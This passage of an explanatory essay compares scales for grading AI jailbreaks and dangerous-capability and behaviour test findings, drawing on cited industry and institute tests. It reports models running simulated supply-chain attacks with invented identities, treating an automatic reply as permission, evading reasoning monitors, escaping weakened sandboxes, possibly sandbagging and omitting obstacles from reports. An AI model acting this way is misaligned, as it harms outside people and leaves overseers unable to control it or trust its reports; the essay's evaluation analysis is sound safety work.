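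If the capability gain is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. She can raise that level if she thinks the scores understate the danger, but she can't lower it. The draft suggests three reasons for raising it:

- One output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
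- The developer can't fix the problem soon, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model.
- The jailbreak combines with other unrepaired weaknesses to create a materially greater risk.

The reason about slow repairs is the only part of the draft that depends much on the cause. To apply it, the grader needs some idea of what the technique exploits, though she could also treat a failed repair attempt as evidence. She can judge everything else from what the model produced, what other tools can do, and how much trouble the reporter had.

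Anthropic illustrates capability gain with a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 in widely used Java software. The jailbreak would have been serious then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the vulnerability. Today, every vulnerability scanner detects it, so the same output from the same kind of jailbreak is CJS-0.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

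The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In November 2026, it released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools can do | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
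| Capability scope | One action or target, and nobody can adapt the technique to others | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A beginner can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

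The framework treats capability gain and capability scope as severity, and the two "ease" scores as likelihood. It adds severity and likelihood to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores.

Without that rule, adding up the scores could rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. A broad, easy and well-known jailbreak that only gets a model to do what free tools already do would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 out of 12. A narrow, secret one that unlocks everything the model can do against one target might score 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4. The useless jailbreak would then rank far above the dangerous one. Anthropic's draft avoids the same problem by stopping when the capability gain is zero.

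The final ratings on both scales combine how bad an attack could be with how likely one is, so they are closer to grades of risk than of severity. A devastating jailbreak known to one researcher could get the same total as a milder one on a public forum, which can hide from the developer that they need different responses. The first needs a careful repair and secrecy until it is fixed, while the second needs a fast repair because people may already be using it.

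In computer security, CVSS covers only a flaw's severity, and a separate system called EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from both for scoring jailbreaks. The Forum's framework already has separate halves, so a company that uses it could report each half next to the final rating.

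The framework is still a draft. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test it against different jailbreaks and has invited comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on it before then.

### One jailbreak on both scales

Suppose a security researcher gets the pharmacy chain vendor's model to write a working attack on the software that controls the dispensing robots. No other model or tool can produce this attack, and an expert would need weeks to write it. The jailbreak works only for this vulnerability. Anyone who knows it can get the attack on the first try and run it without further help. The researcher found the jailbreak in an afternoon, using an ordinary account, and has told only the vendor.

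| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 3 |
| Breadth or scope | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization or deployment | At or near the top | 3 |
| Discoverability or ease of discovery | 0 or full marks | Probably 2 |

The scales agree on the first three rows. The attack is as good as an expert's and could kill patients, it has a single target, and it takes no skill to use.

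They score confidential techniques differently. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but gets full marks if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. The researcher found hers in an afternoon and has kept quiet, so either score is defensible, and the choice could change the level. The Forum's score depends on how hard the technique is to find, so her silence matters less. The technique doesn't score a 3, because nobody can look it up, but finding it took neither much computing nor special access.

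The Forum's approach seems better here. If one person found the technique in an afternoon, another probably can, and the vendor won't hear about it if the second person is a criminal. Anthropic could fix the ambiguity by giving the low score only to techniques that are both confidential and hard to find.

The jailbreak scores 8 out of 12 on the Forum's framework, and its high capability gain should keep the final rating from falling far. Under Anthropic's draft, a grader who had scored discoverability at 0 could still raise the level afterwards, since many pharmacies may use the same robots. The jailbreak can therefore get a high grade on both scales, but on Anthropic's this may depend on the grader choosing to raise the level, whereas the Forum's has a rule for it. A rule is better for an engineer who is grading alone at night and whose managers hope for a low number.

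The scales would also differ more if the vendor's model were weaker. On the Forum's framework, a capability gain score of 3 means that the jailbroken model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards, and a 0 means that it is no better than existing tools. A full jailbreak of a mediocre model could fit both descriptions. A partial jailbreak of the world's most capable model might get only a 2 and still give an attacker far more capability. This is awkward for a framework meant to let companies compare jailbreaks of different models. Anthropic's draft ties its top score to what an expert could do, a standard that doesn't depend on which model was jailbroken.

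### Measuring against a moving baseline

Both scales measure capability gain relative to the other tools available at the time. This makes sense because if a free tool already does the job, blocking another way to do it hardly slows an attacker down, and it takes that option away from defenders. Anthropic's classifiers are based on the same idea, since a vulnerability that only Fable 5 can find is high-risk and one that many models can find is low-risk.

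A jailbreak's grade for capability gain can fall even though nobody has repaired anything. Suppose a jailbreak scores 3 in January, and the developer puts off the repair. In June, another company releases a model that does the same work with few safeguards. The January jailbreak now scores 0, even though there are two ways to carry out the attack instead of one. The developer can still use capability gain to judge how much its own repair would help. A government that wants to know how exposed its hospitals are should look at what attackers can do in total, which has increased.

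For this reason, a grade should include a date and a list of the tools the grader compared. Without the list, nobody can tell whether a later grade of CJS-0 means that the developer fixed the safeguard or that other tools became as capable.

The grade also depends on which tools are on the list. Tom's Hardware gives taking a website offline as an example of a low gain, because attackers can already buy that service on the black market or use language models with fewer safeguards. If poorly protected models count, one careless developer lowers the grade of every jailbreak of other developers' models.

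When a technique works on several models, graders can underestimate how much it helps attackers. Suppose it breaks two equally capable models from different companies, and no other tool comes close to either. If each company compared its jailbroken model with the other's, both would score the gain as zero, although attackers had gained a great deal. The grader can avoid this error by comparing each jailbroken model with what was available before anyone used the technique.

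The emphasis on experts is also debatable. A jailbreak that turns 10,000 beginners into mediocre hackers might do more damage than one that saves a few experts a week each, since a mediocre hacker may be good enough to attack targets with weak defences, such as a small clinic's booking system. Anthropic's draft would give the beginners' jailbreak a lower score for capability gain, and the points for ease of weaponization might not make up the difference.

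### When a broken safeguard scores zero

A jailbreak can defeat a safeguard completely and still score zero. Under Anthropic's draft, zero appears to be the right grade for Amazon's finding, if the company's tests were accurate. A zero means that ordinary measures, such as the platform's own policies and standard cybersecurity ratings, should deal with the jailbreak. The Forum stresses that such a jailbreak can still do harm.

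A score of zero measures what the attacker got, not how well the safeguard works. The bypass is still worrying because a technique that gets a classifier to pass a harmless request might later get the same classifier to pass a dangerous one, perhaps with small changes.

A developer should record which safeguards a jailbreak got past and which ones it would have met next, whatever its capability gain. Anthropic says that besides classifiers, it uses training, access controls and monitoring that looks for misuse afterwards. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the classifier and the model's training, leaving only the monitoring. Counting the remaining safeguards would make this a warning even if the model only fixed a spelling mistake. The developer can then test the same technique on dangerous requests and raise the grade if any get through.

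Anthropic's draft may not let a grader raise the level of a jailbreak that provides no capability gain. Under the draft, scoring stops at zero gain, which suggests that none of the reasons for raising a level apply. A bypass that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination with another weakness would then stay at CJS-0, although the draft lists that combination as a reason for a higher level. It would be safer to let graders raise a zero too.

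### Who decides what counts as a gain

Anthropic proposed its scale at the end of a dispute in which its main argument was that other models could do the same. Under that scale, this argument would give the jailbreak the lowest grade. The argument may well be right, but the company that made it also helped write the rule. Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, is one of the partners drafting the scale. Tom's Hardware finds the Forum's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft and says Anthropic may have contributed to it, though nobody has confirmed that.

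It makes sense for developers to be involved, because they know their own models best and need a scale they can apply within hours. But they also choose the comparison models, run the tests and decide whether the outputs count as equally good, so a developer that wants a low grade can get one by scoring the capability gain as zero. The rule against lowering a level does little to prevent this, because the grade is low from the start.

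An agreed scale could have narrowed the Fable 5 dispute on 12 June but would not have settled it, because the two sides disagreed about capability gain itself. Officials could have asked for a list of the models Anthropic had tested, run the same requests themselves, and said which outputs they thought were worse than Fable 5's. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, later tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and its researchers agreed, according to Anthropic, that both were extraordinarily strong. That judgement covers the safeguards as a whole, so it isn't a grade for the jailbreak.

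As a simple safeguard, the developer and the person who reports a jailbreak could score it separately and keep both sets of scores. If they differ on capability gain, an independent person could repeat the comparison. Until then, the higher score should determine what happens, as it would when two engineers can't agree in time.

This only works if outsiders can report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers need better channels for such reports. On 30 June, Anthropic had already announced a programme on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws, and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, which means before anyone has explained the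 cause. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid or the banking system.

By that stage, the jailbreak is part of an incident. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging the severity of such an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the technique alone. The same jailbreak might produce a rude poem in a chat window or make an agent that controls a robot give a wrong dose. If there is any sign that somebody has used a jailbreak, the grader should also grade the incident, taking into account its credible worst outcome and the remaining safeguards, and respond to the higher of the two grades.

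### What it costs to find one

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for a given model. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity or biological weapons.

The team collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. It then ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts against each of four models. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives the results from July 2026:

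| Model | Estimated cost to find a universal jailbreak | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,200 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,200 | 0 | 0 |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok was $24. On Gemini, random search found 18 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 attacks, while expert-guided search found 231 in half as many. The dollar figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, so a skilled attacker may spend less.

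The $14,200 is a lower limit, because the search never succeeded. All 1,500 attacks on Fable 5 failed. If they had been independent random draws, this would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 500 such attacks would work. But they reused the same building blocks, and FAR.AI says that it tested only a representative set. $14,200 is also little money for a criminal gang, let alone a government. The result shows that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are much harder to break than the other two, but it doesn't show that they are hard enough to break.

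AI Frontiers reports that somebody has since got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with a cyberattack. The leaderboard looked only for universal jailbreaks built from known techniques, so this report doesn't contradict it. Amazon's finding against Fable 5 was so narrow that it probably wouldn't have counted either. Fable 5 probably had its new classifier by the time FAR.AI tested it, so the July result isn't good evidence about the safeguards that worried the government in June.

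Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to the ranking, telling WIRED that it "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. He has a point. FAR.AI's cost figure describes a model's safeguards but doesn't show how much an attacker gains over other tools once a safeguard breaks. A cheap universal jailbreak of a model that knows little about chemistry could matter less than an expensive one of a model that knows a lot. But Google could itself show how severe the Gemini jailbreaks are by publishing a capability gain for some of the 249 that FAR.AI found.

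A cost in dollars would be a firmer basis for the discoverability score than a grader's impression of how hard a technique was to find. Under the Forum's framework, heavy spending on computing already counts as a sign that discovery is difficult, so the Forum could set the score's cut-offs in dollars. The cut-offs would need regular updates because computing gets cheaper and attackers share their tools.

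The leaderboard also shows how low the baseline for capability gain can be. If $24 is enough to find a jailbreak that opens up Grok 4.5's knowledge of hacking, then anything Grok can do is close to being an existing tool, and a jailbreak of a better-protected model that unlocks only the same things would score zero or nearly so. That score fairly reflects how little the better-protected model's developer would achieve by fixing its own model. But a hospital that both models could help somebody attack would benefit from a fix to Grok, and neither jailbreak scale grades that unless somebody also reports a Grok jailbreak and compares it with what attackers could do without one.

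## Grading what evaluations find about a model's behaviour and capabilities

Before releasing a model, developers also test what it can do when nobody is attacking it and how it behaves when a task gives it an incentive to break a rule. These tests produce no victims and usually no chain of failed safeguards to count. OpenAI and Anthropic have written thresholds in advance for dangerous capabilities, but the grade for behaviour depends much more on how the testers set up the test.

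### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Roughly, a model is High in a field such as biology or cybersecurity if it makes existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and Critical if it creates new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. The framework sets the severity of the outcome in advance, so tests only have to show whether the model could help cause it.

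In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, with no human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

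OpenAI graded GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyber capabilities. On 7 August 2026, it gave the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, a provisional grade of Critical, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level. It tightened its internal controls and paused work that didn't comply with them. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical grade.

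Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in its training data. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox when the browser opened a file, and on the operating system it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

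A working attack proves that Astra can find flaws, so nobody had to explain how it does. A failed attempt proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more time, or it might not have tried hard.

### When the question becomes whether safeguards suffice

OpenAI can release a model graded Critical if it decides that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and on 1 September it decided that Astra's did. It considered both the risk that somebody would misuse the model to cause such harm and the risk that the model would cause it by taking actions nobody had asked for.

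OpenAI relies on refusals, classifiers, limits on who gets the advanced functions, and later detection of abuse to counter misuse. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests that came with a jailbreak, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, so the other layers have to stop most of those.

It relies on the model's training to prevent unrequested actions, and on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and stops suspicious work. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. The monitor should therefore get less credit than it would with the older model, even if its code is unchanged.

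The capability grade and the judgement on safeguards should appear side by side, because each is misleading alone. A grade of "Critical" suggests that the model shouldn't be released, and a judgement of "sufficiently minimized" could apply to a harmless model or to a very dangerous one with good safeguards.

The scale also has no level above Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, has the same cybersecurity grade as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suggests that OpenAI may need a further level. In December, the UK institute AISI published a test in which the two models differed in cost despite sharing a grade. They had to take over a simulated company network in which the testers had planted no route for an attack. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs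 and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the newer model's median cost was $168, against $429 for the older one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The test closely resembles OpenAI's second condition, so it is good outside support for the Critical grade. But the network had no security team defending it, one important Windows protection was off, and a faulty router setting let a model reach internal services more easily than AISI had intended. The test therefore doesn't show that either model could reliably break into a well-run company.

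### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds the company uses to grade chemical and biological capabilities. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

In September 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released it with the same biological safeguards as its Fable models.

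Comparing a new model with the previous one is quick, but it can miss gradual change. If each new model were 10% more capable than the last, every comparison would show only a modest difference, yet capability would more than double after eight models. At least some tests should therefore measure every model against a fixed standard.

The results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, show why the standard also has to be specific. Teams of experts used the model in research exercises, and graders scored their reports. According to the findings thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new. Yet in two of the exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without it. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working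 days without the model, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but asks what score would have reached it. Without an answer, two graders could reasonably grade the same exercise differently, one using the feasibility score and the other using the time saved.

### What changes the grade of a behaviour

A behavioural finding shows what a model did in a test, which may be very different from what it will do in real use, so its grade has to take likelihood into account, as the US nuclear regulator's grades for inspection findings do. At least five things should affect the grade, and the last column applies them to a simulation that AISI described on 28 September 2026.

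| Question | Raises the grade | Lowers the grade | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it happen? | In many runs or in ordinary tasks | Rarely, even under pressure | 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs |
| How bad could it be? | Deaths, or harm to many organisations | People could put it right within days | Malicious code in software that others use |
| How realistic was the test? | Close to real work, or to a real incident | A contrived choice that nobody would meet | Simulated, but close to a real incident |
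| Did the model seem to know it was a test? | It behaved well but suspected a test | It behaved badly only because it thought nothing was real | Possibly |
| Were safeguards off? | It happens with them on too | Somebody has shown that they would stop it | Cyber classifiers off |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI gave early versions of the models a security task, and some of them attacked software outside its scope. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (getting malicious code into software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra invented identities and submitted harmless contributions to win trust. Its other invented identities then vouched for the malicious code until the reviewer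 approved it.

Unclear instructions may explain part of the 29.2% rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as permission, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. After AISI listed the local systems that the task covered and ruled out everything else, Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. That lower rate is the relevant one for customers who write clear instructions, but many don't, so a grader shouldn't ignore the higher rate.

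The rates are also less precise than their decimal places imply. Both percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If there were 48 runs each, the 95% range would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. Astra would very probably still be worse than Sol. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but its true rate could still be up to 6%, so it might be no better than Sol.

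Under the illustrative table for agent incidents, the worst outcome is grave because many organisations could install the code. The classifiers were off and there were no other safeguards to count, so the finding is level 4. It would be level 3 if somebody had shown that one safeguard in the released product stops this attack, and level 2 if they had shown that two independent safeguards do. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such behaviour, but a grader needs to see them do it. The quickest test is to rerun the simulation with the safeguards on. A developer should therefore record one grade for the model alone, which matters for its own laboratory because staff there sometimes turn safeguards off, and another for the product, which matters for customers.

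Lowering the severity by a level because the attacks happened in a simulation seems wrong in this case. In July, an agent in AISI's own tests tried much the same thing on a real maintainer, who refused, while the reviewer in the simulation gave in.

### No failures in 300 runs

Most tests of rare behaviour find nothing, and it is easy to read too much into that. Suppose the vendor of the pharmacy agent runs it 300 times with a planted login, and it never touches the login. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record is

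p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

For 300 runs, that is about 1%. The pharmacy chain has 300 shops, so the result is compatible with three misused logins every night. In a million uses, there could be up to 10,000 misused logins.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Events in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 56 |
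| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The third row is close in size to a simulation in which OpenAI gave Astra more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of its coding agent. Astra got roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour. A behaviour that never appeared in the simulation could still occur dozens of times in a million uses.

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. A grader can reasonably ignore the limit if the worst outcome is a wasted afternoon, but if the worst outcome is a death, she should grade as though the true rate were at the limit until the vendor has run more tests or added a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

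The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. A million runs in a mock pharmacy with tidy folders are weak evidence of how a model will behave in a real pharmacy where the login is called "DO NOT USE".

### When a model suspects a test

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it identifies a run as a test, which it does in 270 of the 300 runs. Only the other 30 runs then show how it behaves in real use, and the highest plausible rate of bad behaviour rises from about 1% to about 10%.

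Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave it more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than any earlier Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The fall from 39% to 3.1% could be due to better training or to the model becoming better at recognising tests. Anthropic accepts that the suspicion makes real behaviour harder to predict, and it also relies on transcripts of internal use and on interpretability research.

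Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, since it may attack targets more freely if it thinks they are simulated. AISI calls this kind of awareness the main limitation of its September result. Believing that a target is fake is still a weak excuse, because a model that attacks only such targets can do real damage. Some of the Claude models that broke into real companies had been told that they were in a simulation.

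Capability grades have the same weakness. A model that does badly on purpose in a biology test (sandbagging) may get a lower grade than its capabilities warrant. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in some of its biology tests, though ordinary variation could also explain the scores.

### Two tests that disagree

OpenAI's test of Astra gave the opposite result to AISI's. The company took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking exercises its agents were doing when they attacked Hugging Face, and added a tempting target in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the target in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

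The two tests gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave, which may be enough to explain the different results. Astra might leave the systems around its task alone but still attack a software project on the internet. Or OpenAI's training may have taught it to avoid situations like the Hugging Face incident, which the company had based its test on. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test relates to training, and added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

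A grader with both results should give more weight to AISI's, because one realistic test in which the model often attacks outsiders is enough to disprove the claim that it reliably stays in scope. A clean test like OpenAI's can only put an upper bound on how often the model strays in similar conditions. OpenAI's test is still useful for a narrower purpose, because it suggests that the company has dealt with the particular behaviour behind its worst incident.

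### GPT-6.1 Astra and the decision to release

Findings like these have stopped a release. On 28 September, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico links the decision to concern that safeguards may not be enough for future models.

GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale earlier that month with a similar problem on record. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's system card describes outside tests in which the model tried simulated attacks on open-source maintainers, but the launch announcement doesn't mention these tests. It is unclear why such behaviour held back one model and not the other. GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved this way more often, or OpenAI may have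 become less confident in its safeguards after further incidents in September. The Critical threshold can't have been the reason, because it covers only a model's capabilities.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the report. According to OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Without a published limit for behaviour, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed a test that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. A useful limit would name the test, the highest acceptable rate and the safeguards that were on.

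Findings also changed how OpenAI develops models. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. New Astra models must now pass an alignment test before staff can use them.

### What "low" and "very low" mean

Anthropic also grades the overall risk that a model's misalignment (a tendency to act against its developer's intentions) will lead to catastrophe. In February 2026, it called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic still called the risk "very low", but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*. The label rose to "low" in the system card for Fable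 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and stayed there for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic says it raised the label to "low" because its uncertainty grew after the disclosure of incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It did so without first showing that the new models were more dangerous, which is how a cautious grader should respond to a surprise.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, supports the label with a chain of claims. In outline, they are:

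- The models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.
- The misbehaviour that Anthropic knows about has a low expected harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations has a low expected harm.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or occasional misalignment, and are somewhat likely to prevent one from the pervasive kind.

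This is more useful than a bare label, because a critic can dispute a particular claim. But the words cover a wide range of probabilities. Suppose "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that safeguards prevent the catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means a one in 10,000 chance of unnoticed pervasive misalignment, the chance that it leads to a catastrophe is 0.0001 × 0.4, or one in 25,000. If it means one in 50, the chance is 0.02 × 0.4, or one in 125. Either could be called "low", though the second is 200 times the first and more than most people would accept as the risk of a flight.

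Several claims also depend on the same evidence. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, they could hide both their capabilities and their misalignment. The report lists this among its limitations, along with the chance that capabilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is hardly an independent check if the assessment covers Claude's own honesty.

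### Developers who grade themselves

A developer writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides what the results mean, and earns money if the model goes on sale. It can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be justified, since early thresholds were partly guesses. When a developer changes a threshold, it should grade the current model against both the old and new thresholds, so that outsiders can see whether the change altered the grade.

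thezvi complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data on each new model and then decides by feel whether it has crossed a threshold, though he thinks most of these decisions are good. His main disagreement is over AI research. The system card for Opus 5.5 says that Anthropic's internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling of its pace of development. In November, thezvi reports, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. The estimate concerned a slightly different internal model from Mythos 5.2. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for AI research.

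By METR's best estimate, Anthropic is right by a narrow margin. But the range extends to 3, so a doubling can't be ruled out, and in August OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason to tighten its controls on Astra. Whether a developer acts on the best estimate or on what it cannot rule out can matter more than another month of testing. It should choose between these standards before it sees the results, and for grave outcomes "cannot rule out" is the safer choice.

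Outside testers provide only a partial check, because the developer still decides whether to release the model. AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release. OpenAI's system card lists tests of Astra's alignment by AISI and Apollo Research. Such tests can support a developer's view, as METR's did for Mythos 5.1's research abilities, or count against it, as AISI's simulation did.

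Outsiders also disagree with developers and with each other. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. On cybersecurity, AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while Irregular, a security company, found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Averaging such results would hide the most worrying one, so a developer could instead act on the highest grade until somebody explains the difference. The first things to check are whether the testers had the same version of the model, the same tools and the same safeguards switched off.

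## Working without a full root-cause analysis, and revising the grade

By Monday morning, the pharmacy chain has a provisional level 3, agents switched off in 300 shops and no explanation of what happened. Its managers want a root-cause analysis before anyone turns the agents back on. Hospitals have carried out such analyses for more than twenty years, and people who studied the results developed serious doubts about the method.

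### Why hospitals moved away from root-cause analysis

In 2017, Mohammad Farhad Peerally and three colleagues collected these doubts in *The problem with root cause analysis*, published in BMJ Quality & Safety. Health services had taken the method from industries such as aviation, often without the trained, independent investigators who use it there. The name encourages people to look for a single cause at the end of a single chain of events. Hospital teams worked to tight deadlines, and their reports often recommended weak remedies, such as more training or a reminder of the rules. Because hospitals tended to study only their own incidents, one at a time, the same fault could later harm a patient elsewhere.

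The pharmacy chain could easily repeat these mistakes. It might find that an employee left a login in a shared folder, call this the root cause, and e-mail staff telling them to look after their passwords. Its account would be accurate, but the approval system would still accept any pharmacist's login from any computer.

Under the old Serious Incident Framework of England's National Health Service (NHS), an incident that met the definition of "serious" led to an investigation, normally a root-cause analysis due within 60 working days. In 2022, NHS England published a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, and expected hospitals to switch to it by autumn 2023. The new framework has no general threshold of seriousness. Each hospital decides in advance which kinds of incident it will study in depth, mainly by how much it expects to learn, and can handle the rest with something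 quicker, such as a team debrief. Some events still require a full investigation, including deaths that problems in care probably caused.

An AI company could separate the two decisions in the same way. It would use the severity grade to decide what to switch off immediately, and decide how deeply to investigate based on how much it might learn. A level 2 incident in which an agent does something entirely new may deserve months of work, while the tenth level 3 incident with a familiar cause may need only a repair. But a company with this freedom can decide it has little to learn from an embarrassing incident. It would be safer to investigate every level 4 incident in full and to write down the reasons for not doing so with any other incident.

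### Asking why the controls didn't work

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection. An investigator who works backwards from an accident has to stop somewhere, and often stops at a person to blame or a part that is easy to replace. In Leveson's method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), the investigator starts by diagramming everyone and everything that should have kept the process safe, including the instructions each one gives and the information each one gets back. The investigator then asks why each control failed to prevent the loss, and why the people involved thought they were doing the right thing.

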